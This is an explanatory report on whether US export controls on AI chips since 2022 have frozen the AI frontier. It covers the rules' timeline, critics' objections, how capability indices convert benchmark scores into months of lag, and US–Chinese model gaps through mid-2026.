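# Have controls on AI chips frozen the AI frontier in place? The evidence since 2022

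## The claim that chip controls freeze the frontier, and what the controls restrict

Export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) chips limit which foreign buyers can get the processors used to build and run advanced AI. The United States has applied them to China since October 2022 and, at times, to much of the rest of the world. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them, and Japan and the Netherlands have matching rules for the machines that make chips. American officials defend the controls on national security grounds. Critics, many from countries that came late to AI, argue that the controls freeze the field. They say whoever led when the rules arrived will keep leading, because nobody else can get the computing power to catch up.

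In this report, the frontier is the highest capability that any publicly released AI model has reached by a given date. A follower is a developer or country behind the frontier. Chip controls are the US export rules, and matching rules in allied countries, that restrict advanced AI chips, chipmaking tools and, since November 2026, some remote use of those chips.

### Chips, training and inference

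A chip is a piece of silicon that carries billions of microscopic switches. A laptop's main processor works through a few long chains of instructions very quickly. An AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), does thousands of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. AI models need this because a model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, and it turns a question into an answer by multiplying and adding with them.

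Training sets a model's parameters. The developer feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the prediction, and repeats this over trillions of words. The total amount of calculation is called compute and is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them one addition or multiplication. By January 2025 the top models had taken about 10²⁶ operations to train, according to The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip of that period, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so one H100 would need more than 3,000 years. Ten thousand of them would need nearly four months at full speed, and real training runs stay well below full speed because the chips are idle much of the time until data arrives from memory or from other chips.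 Fast memory and fast links between chips reduce this idle time, and the controls cover memory as well as processors.

Inference is running a trained model to answer users or carry out tasks. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, and a handful of chips can produce it. But every request uses compute, so a developer with many users may need as many chips for inference as for training. The roles of training and inference also overlap more than they used to, since newer "reasoning" models do better on hard problems when they compute for longer before answering.

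One government can ration this equipment because so few firms make it. In *The Compute Hierarchy*, Ereli (2026) puts the American firm Nvidia's share of the AI GPU market at an estimated 88 percent. TSMC of Taiwan makes more than 90 percent of the most advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Under the "foreign direct product rule", the United States claims the right to stop a sale from Taiwan even when no American company takes part. Shivam Kumar, a law student at the University of Allahabad, explains in Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026) that this claim rests on the fact that every advanced chip depends at some stage on American design software or machinery. A firm that defies the rule risks being put on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that cuts it off from American suppliers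 and customers.

### The controls by date

The United States was putting pressure on China's chip industry before it introduced the AI chip rules, and from 2018 it urged the Netherlands to keep ASML's best machines out of China. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) dates the shift in focus to AI to October 2022. By then, officials had noticed "scaling laws", the observed tendency of models to improve as their training runs grow. If that tendency held, developers without chips would be unable to train good models.

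- October 2022: BIS restricted exports of advanced GPUs and chipmaking equipment to China. It also barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip plants, as the International Center for Law & Economics notes in *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*.
- October 2023: BIS tightened the limits to catch the slightly slower chips that Nvidia had modified for Chinese customers.
- December 2024: BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to the whole of China, together with 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tool.
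- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted all countries into three tiers and capped chip imports for the middle one.
- April to July 2025: The Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China, and then agreed to license them again.
- May 2025: The same administration withdrew the diffusion rule.
- January 2026: BIS dropped its presumption of denial for the much stronger H200 and comparable chips, and began to review applications from China case by case.
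- November 2026: BIS extended licensing to data centres that supply "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, wherever the data centres stand.

Laws such as the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 impose duties like testing or disclosure on developers of models above a training-compute threshold, but unlike chip controls, they do not restrict who can buy chips.

Recent US decisions have both loosened and tightened the controls. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judged that the H200 decision helps Chinese firms offset their shortage of training compute in the short term, which is inconsistent with a policy of freezing the frontier. The latest rule closes what McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, calls a loophole that let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy.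 Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also lists new licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which BIS justified by the risk that chips sold there would end up in China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt.

Most of the anger outside China, however, stems from the diffusion rule. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), eighteen allies would have kept essentially unrestricted access to American chips. Countries under an American arms embargo would have had almost none, and all others, including India, fell in between. A country in this middle tier could have imported roughly 50,000 H100-class chips over the three years from 2025 through 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement to align its export controls with American standards. The Diplomat pointed out that a single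 data centre belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, already held 100,000 chips. To prevent workarounds, the rule also restricted renting computing power to train advanced models and required licences to export the parameters of the most compute-intensive closed models, which users can reach only through a service run by the developer or a partner.

These caps were never enforced, because the administration withdrew the rule two days before companies had to comply. In its official explanation, quoted in Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*, the administration conceded part of the critics' case, saying the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status".

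### The American aim and the critics' charge

Critics who allege a plan to stay ahead have good documents to cite. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, gave a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first rule. He said the United States had once used a "sliding scale", which required it to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He argued that this was no longer enough and that, for certain foundational technologies, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022).

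Sullivan's examples were advanced logic and memory chips. He counted AI among the most important technologies, but the lead he demanded in that sentence was in hardware. A hardware lead becomes a lead in models only if followers cannot make up for scarce or inferior chips in some other way. Much of the dispute over the freezing claim depends on whether they can, but both sides tend to skip that question.

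The diffusion rule went further and specified how far behind the frontier AI development in middle-tier countries should stay. BIS wrote that its licensing policy would let buyers in those countries "develop any AI models short of the frontier". Approved companies from those countries could buy chips beyond the national cap, under quotas that corresponded to clusters "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" the size BIS expected the most advanced models to need. The Diplomat, which quotes both passages, concluded that Washington wanted to keep almost the entire world at least a generation behind, in a two-tiered order where a few countries dominate the rest. But it called the plan very unlikely to work and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as proof.

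Others treat the result as settled, or nearly settled. Kumar compares the tiers with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which many developing countries saw as an instrument that "locked in an existing power hierarchy". He writes that a country cannot train competitive models without powerful enough chips, and he fears that the hierarchy will become too entrenched to change. Muzikarova (2025) similarly complained, on behalf of Central and Eastern Europe, that the United States was keeping many of its own allies from "accessing the AI frontier". In Pakistan, Zeeshan Ahmad likens American chip policy to Eisenhower's offer of nuclear technology under American oversight in *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), and asks whether the Global South will own AI or only rent it. He also quotes the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which set a goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged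 global technological dominance".

Chinese leaders have made the charge in more general terms. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang described the risk of an "exclusive game" in which only a handful of nations and firms take part in AI, and he listed scarce chips among the obstacles, according to Cyprus Mail's *China's Premier Li proposes global AI cooperation organisation* (2025). At the same conference a year later, President Xi said in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026) that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and spoke of preventing a "new historical injustice". Neither man blamed the United States by name. They had an obvious interest in the argument, since China is the main target of the controls and was courting developing countries with a new international AI organisation.

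These critics object to different policies. Raj Shekhar, who works on responsible AI at India's software industry association, found the controls of 2022 to 2024 "understandable" but objected to the diffusion rule because it covered about 150 countries and nearly three-quarters of the world's population. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, was discussing the proposal to slow frontier AI when he told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) records that he took the proposal seriously. People who cite the chip controls as a precedent for such gatekeeping are arguing by analogy, so the strength of their argument depends on what the chip controls have actually done.

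The controls also do not explain every country's distance from the frontier. Ereli writes that a country may be "locked out of the AI frontier" because it cannot buy the chips, afford the data centres or guarantee the electricity. He considers the barriers for the poorest countries mainly material; a government with no reliable grid would gain little from being allowed to import unlimited GPUs.

Capability scores cannot settle the whole grievance. India is tied into the chip supply chain and affected by American decisions but has "no say" in them, according to Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026). That would remain true even if Indian models matched the best in the world.

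### Three readings of "frozen"

"Frozen" can mean that followers have stopped advancing, fallen further behind the leaders, or stayed in the same relative position. Capability data can show whether any of these has happened, but evidence for one may be evidence against another.

This report measures how far a follower is behind by its lag, the time between the frontier first reaching a capability level and the follower reaching it. If the best American model reached some level in January 2024 and the best Chinese model reached it in September 2024, the Chinese lag at that level was eight months. If the frontier then reached a higher level in January 2025, the lag would still be eight months if the best Chinese model got there in September 2025, but fourteen months if it got there in March 2026.

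When a follower has not yet reached the next level, its lag is the time since the frontier passed the follower's best score so far. If F(t) is the frontier's score on date t and G(t) is the follower's, the lag L(t) satisfies G(t) = F(t − L(t)). The lag grows by one month every month if the follower stops improving, and it stays constant if the follower retraces the frontier's path at the same pace, however fast that is.

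| Reading | Followers' capability since October 2022 | Lag | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halted progress | Flat | Grows by a month every month | Unchanged |
| Growing lag | Rises, but followers take longer over each step than the frontier took | Grows, by less than a month every month | Unchanged |
| Fixed order | Rises | May grow, hold steady or shrink, but never reaches zero | Unchanged |

Halted progress is the strongest reading and the easiest to refute, since one clearly better model from a follower is enough. Establishing a growing lag requires a series of dates, because a single late model may only mean that one company had a bad year. Fixed order is the weakest reading. It remains true however much followers improve, as long as none of them takes the lead, and it can be true of countries but not developers, as when a new American company overtakes an old one.

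The official aims fit these readings fairly closely. A "sliding scale" of a couple of generations, or the diffusion rule's 12 months, describes a fixed order with a steady lag, while "as large of a lead as possible" suggests a growing lag. Neither the speech nor the diffusion rule was meant to stop followers from improving altogether, and the rule expressly allowed them to build models below the frontier.

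A pattern that fits one of the readings would not by itself show what caused it. American developers already led before October 2022, so they could have kept their lead without the controls. A Chinese lag that began to grow once the controls started to limit Chinese developers would be stronger evidence, but it is unclear when that happened. Chinese firms could keep using chips they had bought before the rules, and until October 2023 Nvidia could still sell them slightly slower versions, so any damage should show up in the models only after a delay.

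## How distance from the frontier is measured in months

Measuring a lag in months requires scoring every model's capability on one common scale. The scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a set way of marking the answers. No single benchmark works for long, because once the best models get nearly everything right, their scores are too close to show which is better. Developers then move on to harder benchmarks, so two models released a year apart may have few in common.

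Two organisations avoid this problem and publish lags in months. Epoch AI, a research group, combines benchmark results into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US government.

### From test results to one score

Both borrow from item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. IRT estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulty together. A question counts as hard if able students get it wrong, and a student counts as able if she gets hard questions right. Each estimate depends on the other, but if enough students answer enough of the same questions, only a narrow range of abilities and difficulties fits the results.

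CAISI (2026) treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It uses the simplest version of IRT, which has one parameter per task:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73 percent if the model's capability is one unit higher and to 95 percent if it is three units higher.

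Under this formula, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal e to the power θ − δ. A given gap in capability between two models therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, easy or hard. CAISI scales its capability scores so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds.

A program finds the values from a table with a row for each model and a column for each task. It adjusts every θ and δ until the predicted probabilities match the recorded successes and failures as closely as possible. CAISI's table for its spring 2026 comparison covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI grouped the benchmarks into five domains and weighted the domains equally.

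The ECI uses each model's overall score on a benchmark instead of its result on each task. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for this score as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models well, but only those whose capability is close to its difficulty. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a steep slope, and a model needs about 13 extra ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has the same difficulty but a shallower slope, and a model needs about 35 points to make the same gain.

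*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind the ECI, used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. The method makes up for the missing scores by using models that were tested on more than one benchmark. If model A beats model B on one benchmark and B beats model C on another, the method can rank A above C even though A and C were never tested on the same benchmark.

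Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would not change the formula's predictions, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent, since scores near either end carry little information. The fit does not use release dates, developers or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the test results.

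According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models had advanced by 6 points a year.

### From scores to months

Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows how the conversion works. Epoch AI scored it in May 2026 and again in September with more test results.

| Model | Released | Score in May 2026 (confidence interval) | Score in September 2026 (confidence interval) |
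|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 (150.8–161.4) | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 (155.1–165.4) | 158.6 (156.1–161.2) |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 (148.4–159.3) | 151.0 (149.4–152.6) |

On the May figures, Gemini 3 Pro was the first American model to score at least 151.6. It came out 153 days before Kimi K2.6, so the lag was five months.

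The other method divides the score gap, the difference between the frontier and the follower on the same day, by the frontier's rate of progress. The best public model on 20 April was GPT-5.4 Pro, about 6 points ahead. At 14 points a year, the frontier gains 6 points in a little over five months.

The two methods give the same lag here because the frontier had been rising fairly steadily. At the older pace of 6 points a year, the same gap would have meant a lag of a full year. If the frontier speeds up while the score gap stays constant, the lag shrinks, so checking whether followers are losing time requires looking at the dates.

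The five-month estimate is uncertain. The confidence intervals in the table give the range in which each model's true score plausibly lies, and in May they all overlapped. Kimi K2.6's true score could have been as high as 159.3, above the central estimate for GPT-5.4 Pro. It could also have been as low as 148.4, which the frontier had passed by August 2025 with GPT-5. In that case, the lag would be more than eight months.

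Overlapping intervals overstate the uncertainty, however, because the scores are based on many of the same benchmarks and their errors tend to go in the same direction. Epoch AI accounts for this by resampling its test results many times, refitting all the scores each time and counting how often the trailing model comes out ahead. By September the intervals of Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro no longer overlapped. The score gap between them had grown to 7.6 points, or six and a half months of progress, while the lag measured from Gemini 3 Pro's release was still five months.

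The measured lag also depends on the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, Epoch AI counted a follower as level with an older leader if the follower scored higher in at least 5 percent of the resampled fits. This rule gave an average lag of four months in early 2026, while requiring a strictly higher central score would have given six. In its long-run comparison of the United States and China, where the lag averages seven months, Epoch AI treated scores within one point of each other as equal.

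Capabilities also advance in jumps as new models are released, and a follower's score usually falls between those of two leading models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) lists three ways to measure the lag in this case. One can measure it from the leading model just below the follower, from the one just above it, or from smooth lines drawn through each country's best models. For Moonshot's Kimi K3 of July 2026, using a preliminary ECI score, the neighbouring models gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months and the smooth lines gave about six.

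All these lags measure how long the follower took to reach a past frontier. The time it will need to reach today's frontier can only be forecast, and may be longer or shorter.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. A week later CAISI published results on nine benchmarks and called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested. Two of the nine were held out, meaning the tasks were not public, so developers could not easily have trained on them. One was PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, and the other was the "semi-private" part of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

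| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
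| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Overall capability score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

V4 matched or nearly matched the leading models in mathematics and science, and it beat Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the five tests in those subjects. Its overall score was still 200 points below Opus 4.6's because it did much worse on hacking, PortBench and abstract puzzles.

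V4 scored 460 points below GPT-5.5. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4's odds of solving a given task. V4 would solve about 7 percent of the tasks that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. On tasks that GPT-5.5 solves 99 percent of the time, V4 would succeed 88 percent of the time, which is why the two look similar on easy benchmarks.

The factor of 14 applies to the odds of solving one task, and it depends on the formula being right. No benchmark in the table on which both models made mistakes shows a ratio that large. On PortBench, for example, scores of 78 and 44 percent give an odds ratio of about 4.5. Benchmark ratios are smaller partly because benchmarks include tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that neither can, and both kinds shrink the difference.

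CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, and put the lag at about eight months. DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months. The test results in its technical report would put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI attributed the disagreement to the choice of tests, because V4 fell behind mainly on benchmarks DeepSeek had not reported.

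V4 did better on price. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it considered similar in both ability and price per token (a token is a short piece of text). V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. The capability score doesn't include cost, so the lag reflects only how good the models are at their best.

### Objections to the scores

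Many of DeepSeek's users did not accept the result. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) describes a popular thread on the forum Hacker News in which users called the evaluation "a hit piece" and attacked the choice of held-out benchmarks. Some suspicion is reasonable, because outsiders cannot inspect PortBench and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls.

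CAISI anticipated part of this and chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. To rule out a faulty set-up, it ran V4 on rented chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. It also did not write the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which V4 trailed by 33 percentage points.

Epoch AI, which is outside the government, provides a better answer. In September 2026 it scored V4 Pro at 149.2 on the ECI. The first model to score higher was GPT-5, at 150, which puts the lag at eight and a half months. Epoch AI and the government share some benchmarks, so this is not a fully independent check, but Epoch AI uses a different formula and mix of tests and also arrives at GPT-5 as the American model for comparison.

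The weighting is harder to defend. Hacking and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each, while mathematics had three. If each domain counts equally, the three tests on which V4 trailed most make up half the total weight, though there were nine tests in all. CAISI could reasonably reply that strong models already score near the maximum on the mathematics tests, so those tests are poor at distinguishing between them. But no set of domains is neutral, and a different set would have given a different number of months.

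A single number can't fully describe a model's capability, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. They found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 results, the single number explained an average of 81 percent of the variation in scores. That is good enough for comparing countries over several years, but a poor guide to which model is best at a particular job.

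The lag can depend on the skill being measured. In its later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, matched an American model from December 2025 overall, a lag of six months. In hacking, it matched an American model from February 2026, a lag of four months.

IRT was built for exams taken by thousands of students, but AI evaluators have only a few dozen models, many of them closely related. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated test results under 18,000 conditions based on six real benchmarks. It found that methods fast enough for large benchmarks could produce unreliable rankings when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly spread. This is a reason to be wary of small differences between scores. It is unlikely to overturn a gap of 460 points, although the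 28-point margin around each score does not account for the possibility that the formula itself is wrong.

A more common problem is having too little data. British and American testers based Kimi K3's overall hacking score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the score a wider confidence interval.

### Why published estimates disagree

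Whether a benchmark is public makes a large difference. The questions of a public benchmark may end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune a model to a well-known test even without copying its questions.

A 2026 study compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it set score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each one and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 followed 4.3 months later. Open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. The results were similar for Chinese models alone.

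The private tests have faults that could exaggerate the gap, so the longer figure is not necessarily the true one, nor the shorter one a product of tuning. OpenAI had access to much of one private test, and the owners of some others had to send their questions to closed developers' servers to test the models. Both could have inflated American scores. Testers who want to keep their questions away from Chinese servers run the Chinese models through other hosting companies, which sometimes run them badly and so could lower their scores.

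The gap between public and private test scores in CAISI's table is another reason for caution. V4 scored 74 percent on the public SWE-Bench Verified but only 44 percent on the private PortBench. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini fell about as far, from 73 to 41 percent. Tuning to the public test probably explains some of the gap, but PortBench may also be harder and better at separating strong models from middling ones. These data cannot show how much is due to tuning.

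Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that tuning can inflate a model's score and that developers may publish only their best results. It runs many tests itself to counter selective publication. It has no complete remedy for tuning, and says its estimates may understate the gap between open and closed models as a result.

#### Percentages on leaderboards

News reports often give the gap between the US and China as a percentage, which makes it sound small. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, put the American lead at 2.7 percent in 2026. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 percent for June, down from 9 percent in May. By October the figure was around 3 percent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

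Such percentages depend on where a scale starts. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 6 percent on the ECI and by 37 percent on CAISI's scale, but V4 matched the same eight-month-old model on both scales. Many leaderboards calculate chess-style Elo ratings from people's votes between pairs of answers. If the leader has 1,500 points, a lead of 2.7 percent is about 40 points, and voters would prefer the leader's answer roughly 56 percent of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave that preference unchanged but cut the lead to 1.6 percent.

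Percentage gaps also shrink as scores approach a benchmark's maximum. Suppose the leader scores 50 out of 100 and the follower 40, and a year later they score 95 and 92. The gap has fallen from 20 percent of the leader's score to 3 percent, but the ratio of the leader's odds of a correct answer to the follower's has risen slightly, from 1.5 to about 1.7. The Bloomberg figures may still reflect real gains by Chinese developers, but converting them into months requires the dates when American models reached the same scores.

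The measured gap also depends on what the leaderboard tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in Arena's tests of building web pages. In the same month, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 failed to take full control of a target program in any of 41 attempts, while the strongest American models succeeded in 20 on average. scaling01 put Kimi K3's lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular ranking that gives 58 percent of its weight to agent work and short coding problems. On the ECI, the same model was three to four months further behind.

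#### Models that laboratories hold back

In this report, the frontier includes only publicly released models, though the best laboratories have had stronger ones in private. Anthropic began offering Mythos Preview to selected organisations on 7 April 2026, but its staff had been using a version since February. scaling01 estimated the model's ECI score at 161, above any model on sale at the time.

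A model like Mythos Preview immediately widens the score gap. It does not necessarily change the backward-looking lag, which depends on when the frontier passed the follower's present level. Kimi K3 came out three months later and scored well below 161, so its lag was the same whether or not Mythos Preview was counted. The forward-looking lag changes more. scaling01 calculated that if the trends at the time continued, Chinese models would reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview and about eight months after Kimi K3.

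American and Chinese companies may both use their models internally before releasing them, so release dates can misstate the lag between them. If an American company uses a model internally for four months before selling it and a Chinese company releases its own after one month, the gap between release dates understates the real lag by three months. Nobody outside the companies knows enough of the internal dates to correct for this.

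## The gap between American and Chinese models since 2022

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, five months after the first chip controls. Some experts at the time put the American lead at three years or more (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 was American, but that Chinese models trailed by only seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

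That comparison covers models released up to December 2025. Newer scores, which Epoch AI published in September 2026, can extend the series. They include Kimi K3 and revise many of the older figures.

### From GPT-4 to Kimi K3

The table uses the September 2026 scores. The shorter lag in each row is measured from the first American model that reached the Chinese model's score, and the longer one from the latest American frontier model that the Chinese model outscored.

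| Chinese model | Released | ECI score | Latest frontier model it outscored | First American model to reach its score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7 May 2024 | 124.6 | none since GPT-4 | GPT-4 (14 March 2023) | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini (12 September 2024) | o1 (17 December 2024) | 1.1–4.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 146.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (31 March 2025) | o3 (16 April 2025) | 6.7–7.2 |
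| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 149.2 | o3-pro (10 June 2025) | GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 8.5–10.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February 2026) | GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March 2026) | 4.4–5.3 |

It is debatable which Chinese model first matched GPT-4. Epoch AI's 14-month maximum comes from its earlier comparison, which counted DeepSeek's V2, released in May 2024, as the first match. On the revised scores, V2 falls 1.6 points short, and the first Chinese model to beat GPT-4 is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released in September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4.

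Either figure makes the Chinese position in 2024 look worse than it was. American developers were also struggling to improve on GPT-4. The frontier rose by only 1.4 points between the releases of GPT-4 and V2, so a lag of 14 months reflected a small difference in capability.

The frontier began to move faster in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. DeepSeek's R1 outscored both 4.3 months later. It scored 3 points below the full o1, which OpenAI had released five weeks earlier. No Chinese model since has trailed the frontier by so short a time.

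American developers then pulled away again. In September 2025, CAISI tested R1, its May 2025 update and DeepSeek V3.1 on 19 benchmarks. It found the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department commissioned the tests, said in response that "American AI dominates". Two months later CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though only a modest improvement on V3.1.

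| Benchmark (percent solved) | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 63.0 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 86.9 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 75.0 |

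In the ten months between R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, Chinese models more than doubled their scores on Cybench and SWE-Bench Verified. By the end of that period, they had nearly caught up with GPT-5 in knowledge and science, and Kimi K2 Thinking beat it on the SMT mathematics test, but they remained far behind in hacking. People who used these models mainly to answer questions could reasonably have thought the gap had closed, but it was still apparent on long technical tasks.

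In the spring of 2026, China was closer to the American frontier than DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag of about eight months suggests. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scored higher and was less far behind. Chris McGuire, one of three fellows who assessed V4 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), accepted the common estimate of a seven-month American lead. He added that the gap might be widening, because American companies were using AI to speed up the development of their next models.

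### The dispute over Kimi K3

Less than three months later, Moonshot, a Beijing start-up with roughly 300 employees, released Kimi K3. The model had 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as V4 Pro. A week earlier, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier" (quoted in The Decoder, *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*). Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 until early 2027.

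Axios said that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled *China has caught up in frontier AI*. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, he argued that the gap, conventionally estimated at six to eight months, had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks". He was less certain in an interview with Chow that month: "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

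#### Weeks or months

Both sides broadly agree on how good Kimi K3 was. Early assessments rated it level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Epoch AI gave the two models similar scores, 157.3 for Kimi K3 and 157.7 for Opus 4.8. Measured from the release of Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 was seven weeks behind.

But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had already scored higher than Opus 4.8 in March, 4.4 months before Kimi K3, so Opus 4.8 was not the frontier when Anthropic released it. The freezing claim depends on when American developers first reached Kimi K3's level, and a lag counted from Opus 4.8 shows only how recently one of them sold a comparable model.

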